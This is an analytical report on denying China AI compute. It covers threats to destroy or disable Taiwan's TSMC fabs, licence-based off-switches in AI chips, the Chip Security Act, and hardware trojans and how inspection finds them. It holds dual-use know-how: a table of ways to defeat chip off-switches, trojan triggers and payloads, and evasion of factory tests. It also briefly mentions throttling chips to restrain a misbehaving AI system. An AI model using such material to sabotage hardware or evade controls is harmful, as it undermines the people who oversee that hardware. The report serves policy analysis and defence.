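McKinney and Harris answer the objection that Taipei would never harm its own economy. They admit that the Taiwanese would have grave concerns, but think Beijing would find a threat to destroy the fabs easier to believe than an American promise to fight a great-power war. That comparison shows only that the American promise is less credible, not that Beijing would believe the threat. McKinney and Harris also argue that refusing even to consider "targeted economic self-harm" would signal to Beijing that Taiwan won't take risks to defend itself. The critics in The National Interest replied that a signal can harm the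 country sending it without being effective.

Taiwan could have a secret plan despite the denials. Such a plan could keep the fabs from an invader, but it would do little to deter Beijing while Taipei denied it. By 2024 McKinney and Harris themselves thought Beijing could reasonably expect to capture the industry intact.

Chen's remark about the golden hen sent a different deterrent message. Like TSMC's former chairman Mark Liu, he was telling Beijing that captured fabs would be useless without foreign supplies and service. Taiwan loses nothing by saying this, and nobody has to destroy anything. But if China thinks it could keep the fabs running for a year, the message is a much weaker deterrent.

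### How much would the threat add to the cost of war?

Chan's most damaging criticism, as Cliff summarises it, is that any war over Taiwan would damage China's economy so much that losing the chip industry would hardly matter by comparison. Cliff agreed. He pointed out that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, and that both countries would very probably stop trading with China if they were fighting it.

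What counts for deterrence is therefore the extra cost that the threat adds to a war. A simple way to write this is

added cost = p × (L − L₀)

where p is the probability, in Beijing's eyes, that someone will really destroy the fabs, L is what China would lose from their destruction, and L₀ is what it would lose in chips anyway because of the war. Suppose that a war would cost China $2 trillion, including $200 billion from the chips it could no longer get. Suppose also that destroying the fabs would raise the loss from chips to $300 billion, and that Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance of it. The threat then adds $50 billion, or 2.5%, to the expected cost of the war. These numbers are invented, but they show why the enormous value of TSMC doesn't by itself make the threat a strong one.

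L₀ is large because the fabs depend on outside supplies and service. The National Interest's critics think an embargo on chips and chip-making equipment would deter China at least as well as wrecking TSMC, with less damage to Taiwan. Even without an embargo, captured fabs would probably produce less and less as supplies and service ran out.

McKinney and Harris doubt that other countries would maintain an embargo on fabs under Chinese control. Russia went on exporting oil and gas while it was fighting in Ukraine because its customers needed the fuel. Those who depend on TSMC's chips might likewise prefer sending spare parts to a Chinese-controlled fab to going without. McKinney and Harris also cite a report that about a tenth of Taiwan's expert chip workers had already moved to China, and they expect that China would secure many of the others through bribery and coercion. Their best argument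 for destroying the fabs is that foreign governments could not reverse it, whereas they could lift an embargo when it began to hurt them.

The calculation above also assumes that Beijing measures Taiwan's value in money. The Chinese government and others dismissed *Broken Nest*, saying that China does not want unification for the sake of semiconductors. McKinney and Harris reply that they never said it did. They treat the desire for unification as constant and were looking for advantages and disadvantages of invasion that an outsider could change. They also quote Chinese commentators who do care about the fabs. Chen Wenling, chief economist of a research centre overseen by China's top economic planning agency, said in 2022 that China must "seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Chinese censors removed the remark. It shows that people near the government have thought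 of the fabs as worth seizing, but not that China's leaders would go to war for them.

Cliff thinks unification would bring China little material benefit, because China already trades with Taiwan and its people travel there. He sees the value of unification as almost entirely symbolic, so outsiders cannot calculate how much Beijing would sacrifice for it. He also argues that the Communist Party cares more about staying in power than about the national economy. If its leaders thought they were about to lose Taiwan for good, Cliff expects they would accept almost any losses to prevent it.

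McKinney and Harris themselves think that an invasion would most likely follow one or more crises that led Beijing to see waiting as hopeless. If Cliff is right, an economic threat would have the least effect at that point. It could still help in calmer years by giving cautious officials in Beijing one more reason to wait. Cliff accepts this and would take the proposal seriously as an addition to military defence, but he thinks relying on punishment alone would be foolish.

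### Who would lose the most?

McKinney said in the 2021 interview that the world economy would suffer too, but China would bear most of the cost. This is doubtful, at least for AI chips, because American companies buy far more of them than Chinese companies do. Taiwan would lose the centre of its economy and perhaps some of the reason other countries care what happens to it.

The critics in The National Interest add that this threat endangers Taiwan's own assets rather than the enemy's, as a threat normally does. They think China might even welcome the destruction of TSMC. They also worry that Taiwan would run short of chips for its missiles. That seems exaggerated, because missiles generally use older chips, and an advanced fab takes months to finish a wafer anyway.

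McKinney and Harris accept that their plan would have a "great economic cost" but argue that a war between the United States and China would cost far more. That comparison works only if the threat replaces an American commitment to fight. If Washington kept that commitment, Taiwan added the threat to its fabs, and deterrence failed, the result could be both a war and the loss of the fabs.

An attack on the fabs would also do nothing to stop an invasion that had already begun, as the National Interest's critics point out. It could still deprive China of the factories, which might be worth doing for its own sake. But a government would then have to show that the loss to China justified the loss to everyone else, without counting the prevention of a war among the benefits.

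### How the premises have aged

The 6% figure was misleading even in 2021. McKinney and Harris took it from TechNode (2021), which reported that companies headquartered in China made 5.9% of the chips sold there in 2020, by value. Factories in China made 15.9%, though most of that came from foreign and Taiwanese companies such as TSMC and Samsung. Caixin Global (2021), citing the same market research, reported that about 60% of the chips sold in China went into products for export, so China did not "use" most of them in the ordinary sense. McKinney and Harris give the figure as 16% in their 2024 monograph.

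China produced 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*), but this total counts a cheap power controller the same as an AI accelerator. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, finds that Chinese fabs are running at full capacity and making money on older kinds of chip, but that China still lags in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced chips. A forecast in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) is that China will meet 66% of its own needs for advanced chips by 2035. If that is roughly right, China would be much less vulnerable to the loss of TSMC by then, but it is still vulnerable today.

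American policy has changed the threat's deterrent value more than Chinese industry has. In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls that cut China off from the most advanced chips and from much of the equipment for making them. McKinney and Harris think this was a mistake for deterrence, because China now suffers in peacetime a loss that it would once have faced only if it went to war. "Soon, nothing will be left to take away", they write in the monograph. In a podcast on the monograph, McKinney named three deterrents that still operated: Taiwan's own defences, the threat of Western economic warfare and the possibility that the United States would fight. He did not list the loss of TSMC separately.

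Chinese companies still use smuggled chips made by TSMC and rent others abroad, so the claim that nothing will be left is an exaggeration. Destroying the fabs would end both sources as existing chips aged. However, Beijing is preparing to do without them and has been pressing Chinese AI companies to use more domestic chips, according to Liu (2026), in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*.

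Export controls have also made the fabs more attractive to capture. McKinney and Harris argue that countries that could not make or buy something have sometimes taken it by force. They fear that the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island, has turned into a "silicon magnet". They propose showing that Taiwan would break the fabs before it let China take them. In 2021 they had mostly presented the loss of TSMC as a punishment, because China would suffer without it. The later argument is closer to deterrence by denial, because China would not gain something it currently lacks.

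The AI boom has strengthened this later argument, because even a fraction of the fabs' normal output could match China's current supply of AI computing power. China would also need chip designs and suitable memory, but memory is becoming less of an obstacle. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, increased its revenue about sevenfold in a year, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. But high prices account for some of that growth, and ordinary memory is easier to make than the stacked kind that AI accelerators need.

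TSMC has also been building fabs abroad. Its first plant in Arizona began volume production of four-nanometer chips in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced the first wafer made there for its Blackwell accelerators. As such plants grow, the United States would lose less if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, which makes an American threat to destroy them somewhat more credible. Taiwan would still lose just as much. Chen Wenling cited TSMC's move to America as a reason for China to act before the move was complete, so the new plants could also make Beijing more impatient.

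### Destroying the fabs or switching off the machines

A remote shutdown of the EUV machines might be reversible, whereas a blown-up fab would take years to rebuild. McKinney and Harris moved slightly towards disablement in 2024, when they wrote that Taiwan could threaten to "destroy or disable" its chip industry.

Destroying the fabs would achieve more against a lasting occupation than disabling the machines remotely, because it would also eliminate the DUV scanners and most of what Chinese engineers could study, and it needs no data link. But someone on the island would have to prepare and carry out the destruction, or American forces would have to attack. ASML could shut down the machines even if Taipei refused to wreck its own industry.

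During the fighting, the world would lose about the same supply of advanced chips whether or not the fabs were destroyed. Afterwards, who suffered from their destruction would depend on who won. If China held the island, the loss would fall mainly on China. If Taiwan drove the invaders off, it would have lost its leading industry for nothing, and its customers would wait years for a replacement.

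A government trying to deprive China of the fabs would therefore prefer to wait until defeat was nearly certain. But the longer it waited, the greater the chance that Chinese soldiers would reach the fabs first. McKinney and Harris's automatic trigger avoids that danger by acting as soon as someone confirms an invasion, but it would destroy the fabs when Taiwan might still win. A reversible shutdown would suit those first days better, because Taiwan could restart the fabs if it won.

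## Can AI chips be built to stop without permission to run?

Engineers could probably build AI accelerators that stop when they no longer have permission to run, but nobody is publicly known to have made one. Only new chips could have this feature, because nobody can add the circuits after a chip leaves the fab. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would not require such an off-switch.

### Why the chip has to ask

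The simplest idea would be to send the chips a stop command, as ASML reportedly can to its EUV machines. This would usually fail with smuggled chips, because the owner can keep them in a shielded building with no internet connection, and the sender may not know which country they are in.

In James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a chip runs only while it keeps receiving permission, so an owner who cuts the connection disables the chip instead of protecting it from a shutdown command. An accident can disable it too. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup if the network fails. The risk is easier to accept in a data center than in a fab, because a data center that loses a few hours of computing can usually repeat the work.

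### How a licence works

Thousands of small security blocks would sit among the ordinary circuits of each accelerator. Every block controls some simple job that the chip needs for correct results. One might carry out part of an addition, while another sends data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Each block also keeps a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers up. The block then gets permission in five steps:

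1. It generates a long random number.
2. The chip's owner forwards the number to whoever holds the signing key.
3. If the key holder approves, it signs the number with a private key. The signature is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the two match, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its job.

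The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and each block takes two licences a day for five years. Together they will use about 36 trillion random numbers. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

The allowance is measured in operations rather than days, so a rival who lost permission could make the remainder last longer by using the chips less, although a power cut would reset it to zero. The key holder would also have to avoid granting large allowances in advance, because a government preparing for war could save them up.

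The blocks would take up little room. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, which at four transistors per gate comes to 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 per block. For 10,000 blocks on an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the sum is

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million, and 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%.

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting a circuit against electrical snooping and interference takes extra space, power and design effort. But even blocks five times as large would occupy only 2.5% of the chip. Fitting thousands of them in without slowing the chip may be harder than finding the space. A fault in the blocks could also stop a customer's accelerators.

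### A public design with a secret key

Publishing the design, as Petrie has done, does not weaken it, because the private key is never on the chip. A rival who studied every transistor of a block still could not sign a licence. A hidden trojan, by contrast, loses much of its value once the rival knows where to look. The owner of a declared off-switch could even let the rival's engineers watch a test chip shut down, which would make the threat more believable without showing them how to defeat the switch.

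Buyers would still have to trust that the manufactured circuit matches the published one and that nobody has copied the key. Operators who keep a data center off the internet for security may also object to sending out a stream of random numbers, since they could not tell whether the numbers concealed stolen data.

The signature on a licence proves that the key holder approved a number, but it doesn't show where the chip that generated the number is. A company that bought 100,000 accelerators and secretly sent half of them to China could keep requesting licences for all of them and forward the replies. The key holder would need another way to check where the chips were, such as inspections or location verification.

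### Ways to defeat the switch

Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret, non-state project with about a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Stopping a government that works openly on chips it possesses is a more ambitious goal, and the one that matters most for denying compute to China. The design has to withstand attacks on both the chips and the system that issues licences.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Proposed defence |
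|---|---|---|
| Reusing a licence | Gives the block an old licence again | A new random number each time |
| Avoiding the blocks | Rewrites a program to use only circuits that no block controls | A layout in which several blocks control every route |
| Glitching | Disturbs the voltage or fires a laser so that a block skips its check | Thousands of separate blocks, checks at random moments, and detectors that reset the allowance |
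| Editing the circuit | Rewires the block with an ion beam | Circuits too fine for most editing tools, with security transistors right next to the ones that do the work |
| Reading out secrets | Probes the chip or measures its power use | Only the public key on the chip |
| Sabotaging manufacture | Adds a backdoor during design or production | Audits of the design, and dismantling a sample of finished chips |
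| Breaking the cryptography | Forges licences | Several different schemes in each chip |
| Stealing the signing key | Issues unlimited licences | Secure hardware, several signatories, and different keys for different batches |
| Destroying the signing key | Disables the chips permanently | Encrypted backups in several places |
| Cutting the network | Prevents licences from arriving | Licences that last for days, and other ways to deliver them |

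The large number of blocks is a strong defence against anyone who attacks them one at a time. To disable just over half the blocks on 10,000 chips, an attacker would need more than 50 million successful edits. Ansari agrees that even a state with excellent laboratories could not do this to thousands of chips.

The blocks give much less protection against an attack that works on all of them at once. A stolen key, a forged signature or a backdoor added at the factory could unlock a whole production run, so a state would probably try one of these first. A mistake in the block's logic might do the same if every block contained it. Petrie proposes using several different block designs partly for this reason.

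Ansari also describes an alternative layout that puts the controls in a single processor inside a tamper-proof case. If someone breaks in, the processor wipes its secrets and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Engineers could protect one case more thoroughly than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker would also have only one thing to defeat.

Under a treaty, chips may not need perfect protection. Ansari suggests it would be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors could find later, as with nuclear safeguards. That would not help with chips smuggled into a country that admits no inspectors.

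### Who would hold the keys?

Petrie leaves open who should decide which chips may run, but mentions domestic regulators and countries bound by an international agreement as candidates. The simplest American arrangement would give the key to Nvidia or the Commerce Department. The U.S. government could then disable a foreign customer's chips without asking anyone abroad. Foreign customers would have good reason to object, and Ansari doubts that many governments would accept another country having that power over them.

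Sharing the key would address both theft and abuse. If each licence needed signatures from any three of five holders, a thief would have to compromise three of them, the system could survive the loss of two, and no single government could stop the chips.

Ansari reports a proposal to require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments, and thinks this could reduce any one party's control over the switch. That is true of a majority rule, but requiring unanimity would give each government more control, because the chips need approval to keep running and any one government could stop them by refusing to sign. Under the three-of-five rule, three governments would have to refuse.

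Shared control would also make the switch less useful to the United States. If China invaded Taiwan, the United States would have to persuade two other key holders, whose own companies might be doing business with the chips' owners, to withhold their signatures. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what should happen when a key holder doesn't respond.

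The key holder would also have to guard against losing the keys. If Nvidia put the same circuits into chips for American data centers, an enemy that destroyed every copy of the key could shut those chips down permanently. A stolen key would be almost as bad, because the matching public key is part of the circuit and the key holder could not cancel it on chips already sold. Using a different key for each batch would limit the damage.

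### One signature scheme for the life of a chip

Petrie's main block checks signatures with ECDSA, a widely used scheme based on elliptic curves. It is secure only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do that, and mathematicians might find a weakness sooner. Researchers have already broken MD5 and SHA-1, two widely used functions that digital signatures once relied on, by producing two different files with the same digital fingerprint.

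Software companies could replace MD5 and SHA-1 largely through updates, but nobody can update a scheme that is part of a chip's wiring. Ansari points out the same problem in existing security hardware, where the owner has to replace the device if its built-in scheme becomes unsafe. A rival holding chips with a breakable off-switch would not want to replace them.

The government relying on the switch might not notice that licences were being forged. A state that had learned to forge them could hide this by continuing to request genuine ones. The key holder would discover the forgery only when it refused permission and the chips still ran.

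Petrie anticipates this risk and recommends mixing several methods in each chip, including some that resist quantum computers. If each of four methods were used in a different quarter of the blocks, breaking one would free only that quarter, and the chip would still give wrong results.

Some alternative blocks share a secret key with the key holder, but they have to store it on the chip, where an attacker can try to read it. Petrie also sketches an alternative without cryptography, which stores 10,000 secret bits and requires 50 of them for each licence. Each licence reveals part of the secret, so after 100 licences an observer might know half of it.

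### Firmware licences, location checks and throttling

A licence check in firmware would be quicker to introduce than new circuits. Nvidia's H100 already verifies the signature on its firmware when it starts, and can prove to another computer which firmware it is running. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND for "offline licensing", in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells a version of the basic idea, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

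But Intel's customers are not hostile states. Nvidia designed the H100's protections for cloud companies whose customers share machines, and according to RAND, those protections do not secure the chip's operation against physical attack. Petrie first proposed a firmware switch, then moved to a design with thousands of blocks because a skilled attacker might defeat firmware at a single point. Nvidia might be able to add a firmware licence to some existing chips through an update, but someone with smuggled chips would have no reason to install it.

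A server can verify a chip's location by sending it a challenge that only that chip can answer and measuring how long the answer takes. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so it could not appear to be nearby unless someone had extracted its identifying secret and put it in a device near the server. A late answer is weaker evidence of location, because a slow network could have caused the delay.

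Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers, costing less than a million dollars in total over several years, would be enough to check where chips are. Combined with a licence, this check could become a "region lock", which would stop a chip that failed to prove its location.

Throttling would slow a chip without stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated restrictions on the memory system of an Nvidia A100, an older data-center GPU. Cutting the shared cache, which holds data for reuse, to an eighth of its size reduced the speed of prompt processing by 80%. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced the speed of answer generation by the same amount. Each restriction had almost no effect on the other stage, so a throttle would need both. The changes took full effect in well under a millisecond and slowed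 most other kinds of software much less.

These results come from software simulations of language models during inference, not from a physical chip or from training. Ma and Forzani were mainly considering an AI system that misbehaves in a data center whose operators want to restrain it. They allow for a human attacker with access to the chip, but assume the attacker cannot alter the hardware. One of their suggested triggers is a signed command from outside, which the holder of a smuggled chip could block. For compute denial, the slowdown would have to begin when a licence ran out.

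A throttled chip's usefulness depends on how severe the restriction is. After an 80% cut in performance, 100,000 chips would do the work of 20,000, which could still be very useful to a rival. If they were limited to 1% of their normal performance, as in RAND's proposal, they would do the work of 1,000.

| Mechanism | Effect on a smuggled chip | State of development | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
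| Location verification by timing | Keeps running but fails the check | The H100 has suitable security features; Ansari rates the software version near-term | Possible on some, if the owner cooperates |
| Firmware licence | Slows down or stops | A design that builds on features the H100 already has | Possible on some, if the owner cooperates |
| Embedded off-switch | Stops | A design without a working prototype | Impossible |
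| Memory throttling | Slows down, if the trigger works | A simulation | Impossible |

### What would the Chip Security Act require?

Accounts of the Chip Security Act differ on whether it would put kill switches into American chips, probably in part because its text has changed.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version of U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also told the department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the department judged any additional mechanism appropriate, it had to require that mechanism within two years. The original bill did not require disablement, but it gave Commerce a way to impose it later.

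Supporters tried to attach the Act to that year's defense bill. A draft amendment from August, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), kept the location requirement but extended the deadline to a year. The Act did not become law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after the Supermicro smuggling charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

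In June the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a similar text as an addition to the next defense bill. This version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), no longer mentions modifying the functionality of smuggled chips. It bars reading the Act as directing Commerce to require location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware, or any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". If a location check fails, the exporter may have to report this to Commerce, but the chip keeps working.

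The June text of the Chip Security Act does not order Commerce to require kill switches, but it doesn't prohibit Nvidia from building one, and it leaves the department's powers under older export-control law intact. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supporting the bill, therefore overstates its case in claiming that the text "explicitly forbids" them. The bill also lets Commerce require enhanced mechanisms later. It is unclear whether Commerce could use that power to demand a kill switch, since a court might take the clause on kill switches as a sign that Congress did not intend it.

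Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill by mid-October. In November, Newsroom America listed the Chip Security Act among three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version. The act is probably also among the bills that Tim Scott backed on December 3. The best known of those bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Faisal reported. The wording of the Chip Security Act could still change before Congress votes.

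The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would give attackers another way into the chips.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, disputes that tracking is infeasible. In comments to MIT Technology Review, reported by Newsroom America, he recalled Nvidia's representatives privately telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they had put nothing in writing. Nvidia, which denies Chinese accusations that its chips contain backdoors, did not respond to requests for comment.

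Foster's account is plausible because the H100 already has most of what timing signals require, though he wants the bill to pass and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But he was describing a way to track chips, and an off-switch would also have to keep working after a hostile government had taken the chip apart.

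## What could a hidden trojan do, and how might it be found?

A hidden trojan could stop an AI accelerator, slow it down or make it give wrong results. Researchers have shown that very small changes to a chip can escape ordinary testing, but a state with the resources to take many chips apart might well find a trojan eventually. No publicly documented trojan has disabled an AI chip.

### Stopping, slowing and corrupting

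A chip with a trojan works normally until the trigger activates the payload.

A payload that stops the chip takes away the most computing power at once, but it alerts the owner. The saboteur could probably use such a trojan only once, because if thousands of accelerators failed within an hour, the owner would suspect sabotage, examine some of them and distrust every other chip of the same model.

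Slowing the chips is harder to notice. When thousands of accelerators train a model together, they often have to wait for the slowest one before starting the next step. If 100 chips out of 10,000 drop to half speed, the average speed falls by only 0.5%, but each training step could take up to twice as long until the operators find and replace the slow chips. They would probably find them fairly soon, because operators watch for chips slowed by ordinary faults.

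A trojan could also make a chip give wrong results without slowing it down. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes a trojan in a small AI accelerator on a programmable test board that went undetected through the whole design process. Once active, it made the AI model less accurate without changing the model itself. The accelerator still ran at close to its normal speed, so operators who monitored only speed would have missed the trojan.

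That accelerator was tiny and ran an already trained model, so the experiment is weak evidence about sabotaging the training of a large model. Developers monitor how well a model is learning and would notice large errors, while training can absorb many small errors without much damage. The payload would therefore have to do significant harm without being noticed.

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes a slower attack, in which tampering makes a chip's arithmetic circuits wear out early. The errors are meant to appear only after the chip passes factory tests. The owner might blame them on poor quality, which is sometimes the real cause. Popular Science's *Hacked Hardware Could Cause The Next Big Security Breach* recounts how Raytheon and a US Senate committee traced suspect transistors through five companies to China, but an investigation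 found an accidental production error.

A state facing an invasion would want the chips to stop at a chosen moment, so early wear would be of little use to it. Early wear and small errors are better suited to slowing a rival over several years.

### Setting it off in an isolated data center

Popular Science lists several ways to activate a hidden kill code, including a text message or email, a radio signal to a tiny antenna on the chip, and an internal time bomb. A shielded, offline building would defeat an ordinary stop command, and it would probably block the messages and the radio signal too.

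A time bomb needs no signal, but the saboteur has to set it before the chip leaves the fab, perhaps years before anyone knows whether there will be a war. It goes off even if there is no war. Its timing may also be unreliable. *FINN-Tro* used counters as triggers, and a counter that tracks how much work a chip has done runs faster on a busy chip. A counter that runs out after three years on a chip in use 90% of the time would take four and a half years on a chip in use 60% of the time.

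An isolated data center still has to take in software and training data, so the trigger could be a rare pattern hidden in them. This would work only if the owner chose that material and the pattern survived the owner's filtering and conversion. If the saboteur put the pattern on the public internet, American companies might collect it too and set off the same trojan in their own chips.

An insider could bring the trigger in by hand. But someone with that much access could do serious damage without a trojan.

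### Who could put it there?

A trojan has to enter the circuit before the chip is finished. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, lists three stages at which this can happen: design, integration (when the designer combines its own circuits with ones bought from other companies) and manufacturing.

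In *DARPA looks for ways to verify integrated computer chip security*, Magnuson reports that Dean Collins, a manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, also included packaging. The difference may be one of definition. An accelerator's package contains several pieces of silicon, including stacked memory, so someone could tamper with the product during packaging without changing the main chip. USC Viterbi's *Disruptive Electronics* adds testing and distribution, where someone could at least swap a good chip for an altered one.

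Rekhi and colleagues also rate the danger of different conspiracies on a relative scale from 0 to 10. A conspiracy at all three stages scores 10, one without the manufacturer scores 8, and one without the designer scores 6. They consider designers the most dangerous because they know the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident. They argue that manufacturers have to add circuitry to a finished layout, which makes a trojan easier to find.

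*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take the manufacturing stage more seriously. Chip designers build most of their logic from a library of small standard circuits called cells. Someone with access to the design files could replace one cell with another of the same size, and the fab would produce the altered chip by its normal process. One person could do this without anyone else at the company knowing.

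An American agency would choose between Nvidia and TSMC as the place to insert a trojan. Nvidia's engineers could hide it best, but the company would be risking its whole business, and so many people review and test a new design that several might have to know. Without Nvidia's help, the agency could recruit someone inside TSMC or alter the files on their way there. It would then have to get the change past the people who test the finished chips, which is why Rekhi and colleagues call testing a critical stage.

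### What the saboteur cannot do

The saboteur can test the trojan on its own chips before the sale, but not on the rival's chips afterwards. It cannot check whether the trigger still gets through after the rival changes its software, or whether the rival has already found the implant and worked around it. Triggering the trojan in a few of the rival's chips as a test could reveal it. A government that used the trojan in a war would therefore be relying on something it had never tested under real conditions.

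Aiming the trojan at one buyer is also difficult. A fab normally prints every chip of a given model from the same set of patterns, so a trojan meant for China would be in American data centers too. By the Epoch AI figures given earlier, there is about seven times as much AI computing power in the United States as in China. If the trojan were in all of it, anyone who learned the trigger could threaten far more American computing power than Chinese.

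Smuggling makes it harder to target a trojan at China, because smuggled chips start out as ordinary sales to other countries. A model designed for the Chinese market, such as Nvidia's H20, would be much easier to target, but Chinese inspectors would also have the most reason to examine it.

The saboteur also cannot repair a flawed trojan. *Old Trick Threatens the Newest Weapons* (Markoff, 2009) quotes the retired US general Wesley Clark, who warned possible victims that "maliciously tampered integrated circuits cannot be patched." If the trigger went off by accident, the only remedy would be to replace the chips, including those in friendly countries.

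### Small changes that pass ordinary tests

Factory testing checks a chip's responses to only a selection of inputs, because there are too many to try them all. If a trojan activates only on one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try every possibility. Tests that omit that number won't reveal the trojan.

The Pentagon began to worry about hidden trojans in the early 2000s, as more of its chips came from abroad. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008) reports that in January 2008, DARPA sent three contractors versions of a chip containing malicious circuits and gave them until the end of May to find as many of the circuits as they could.

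Academic researchers then showed how small such changes could be. Dorschel and colleagues cite a 2013 paper on trojans that alter only the doping of a few transistors (the impurities that determine how they conduct electricity). The shapes of the transistors and wires stay the same, so an ordinary image of the chip shows nothing unusual. A year later, another group showed that a suitable electron microscope technique can reveal differences in doping. In 2016, *A2* described an extremely small trojan confined to one spot on the chip.

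### Comparing chips with their design files

The best public test of physical inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) examined chips from four manufacturing generations. Thorben Moos had designed the chips for earlier research, so the group had the chips and their design files. Moos changed the files so that each chip differed from its file in ten places, because the group could not add trojans to finished chips.

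In four of those places, the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler, as if someone had added a circuit. In the other six, the chip had a different cell from the one in the file. The four chips contained 3.4 million cells altogether, and 40 of them, or about one in 85,000, were altered.

The blue team did not know what the changes were or where to look. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, which destroyed the chip, and then took thousands of pictures of the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software compared the pictures with the design files, cell by cell.

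| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip, the most advanced of the four. There were 517 false alarms, many caused by dust or debris on the samples. Someone has to check each one by eye, but at a minute each that would take less than nine hours. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, Puschner said the results gave cause for "cautious optimism".

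Checking an AI accelerator would take much more work. The team examined slightly less than one square millimeter of the 28-nanometer chip, while Nvidia's H100 measures about 814 square millimeters. At the same speed, one microscope would need roughly three and a half years to cover an H100, and longer still to show its finer details. A government could use many microscopes at once, and the researchers point out that some machines are designed specifically for imaging chips. At the false alarm rate for the 28-nanometer chip, an accelerator with a billion cells would also produce about 245,000 false alarms.

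The method also assumes that the design file contains no trojan, which is reasonable for a company that suspects its foundry. A Chinese laboratory would have to suspect Nvidia as well, and if Nvidia had put the trojan into the design, the chip would match the file. The laboratory might not have the file anyway, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes reports that thieves have already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips.

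### Newer chips and AI-assisted inspection

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same pictures in 2026 to find out why the 28-nanometer chip had been harder. Their software identified each cell by its vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first study had missed, and cut the false alarms for replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip from 343 to 91. On the 65-nanometer chip it did much worse than the original method, with more than 5,000 false alarms, because it mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias.

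In all four cell libraries, some pairs of cells with different functions looked the same or almost the same from the back, a problem that better software would not solve. In most of these pairs, one cell gave a 1 wherever the other gave a 0. The 28-nanometer library had five pairs whose dots matched exactly, and its cells generally looked more alike than those in the other libraries.

To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the researchers altered the design of a small processor so that it treated every program as fully trusted. This took two swapped cells in the 28-nanometer version and three in the 65-nanometer version. They manufactured neither version. A trojan like this is always on, so the first program to try something forbidden would expose it. A trojan that waited for a signal would need many more changes, giving inspectors more to find.

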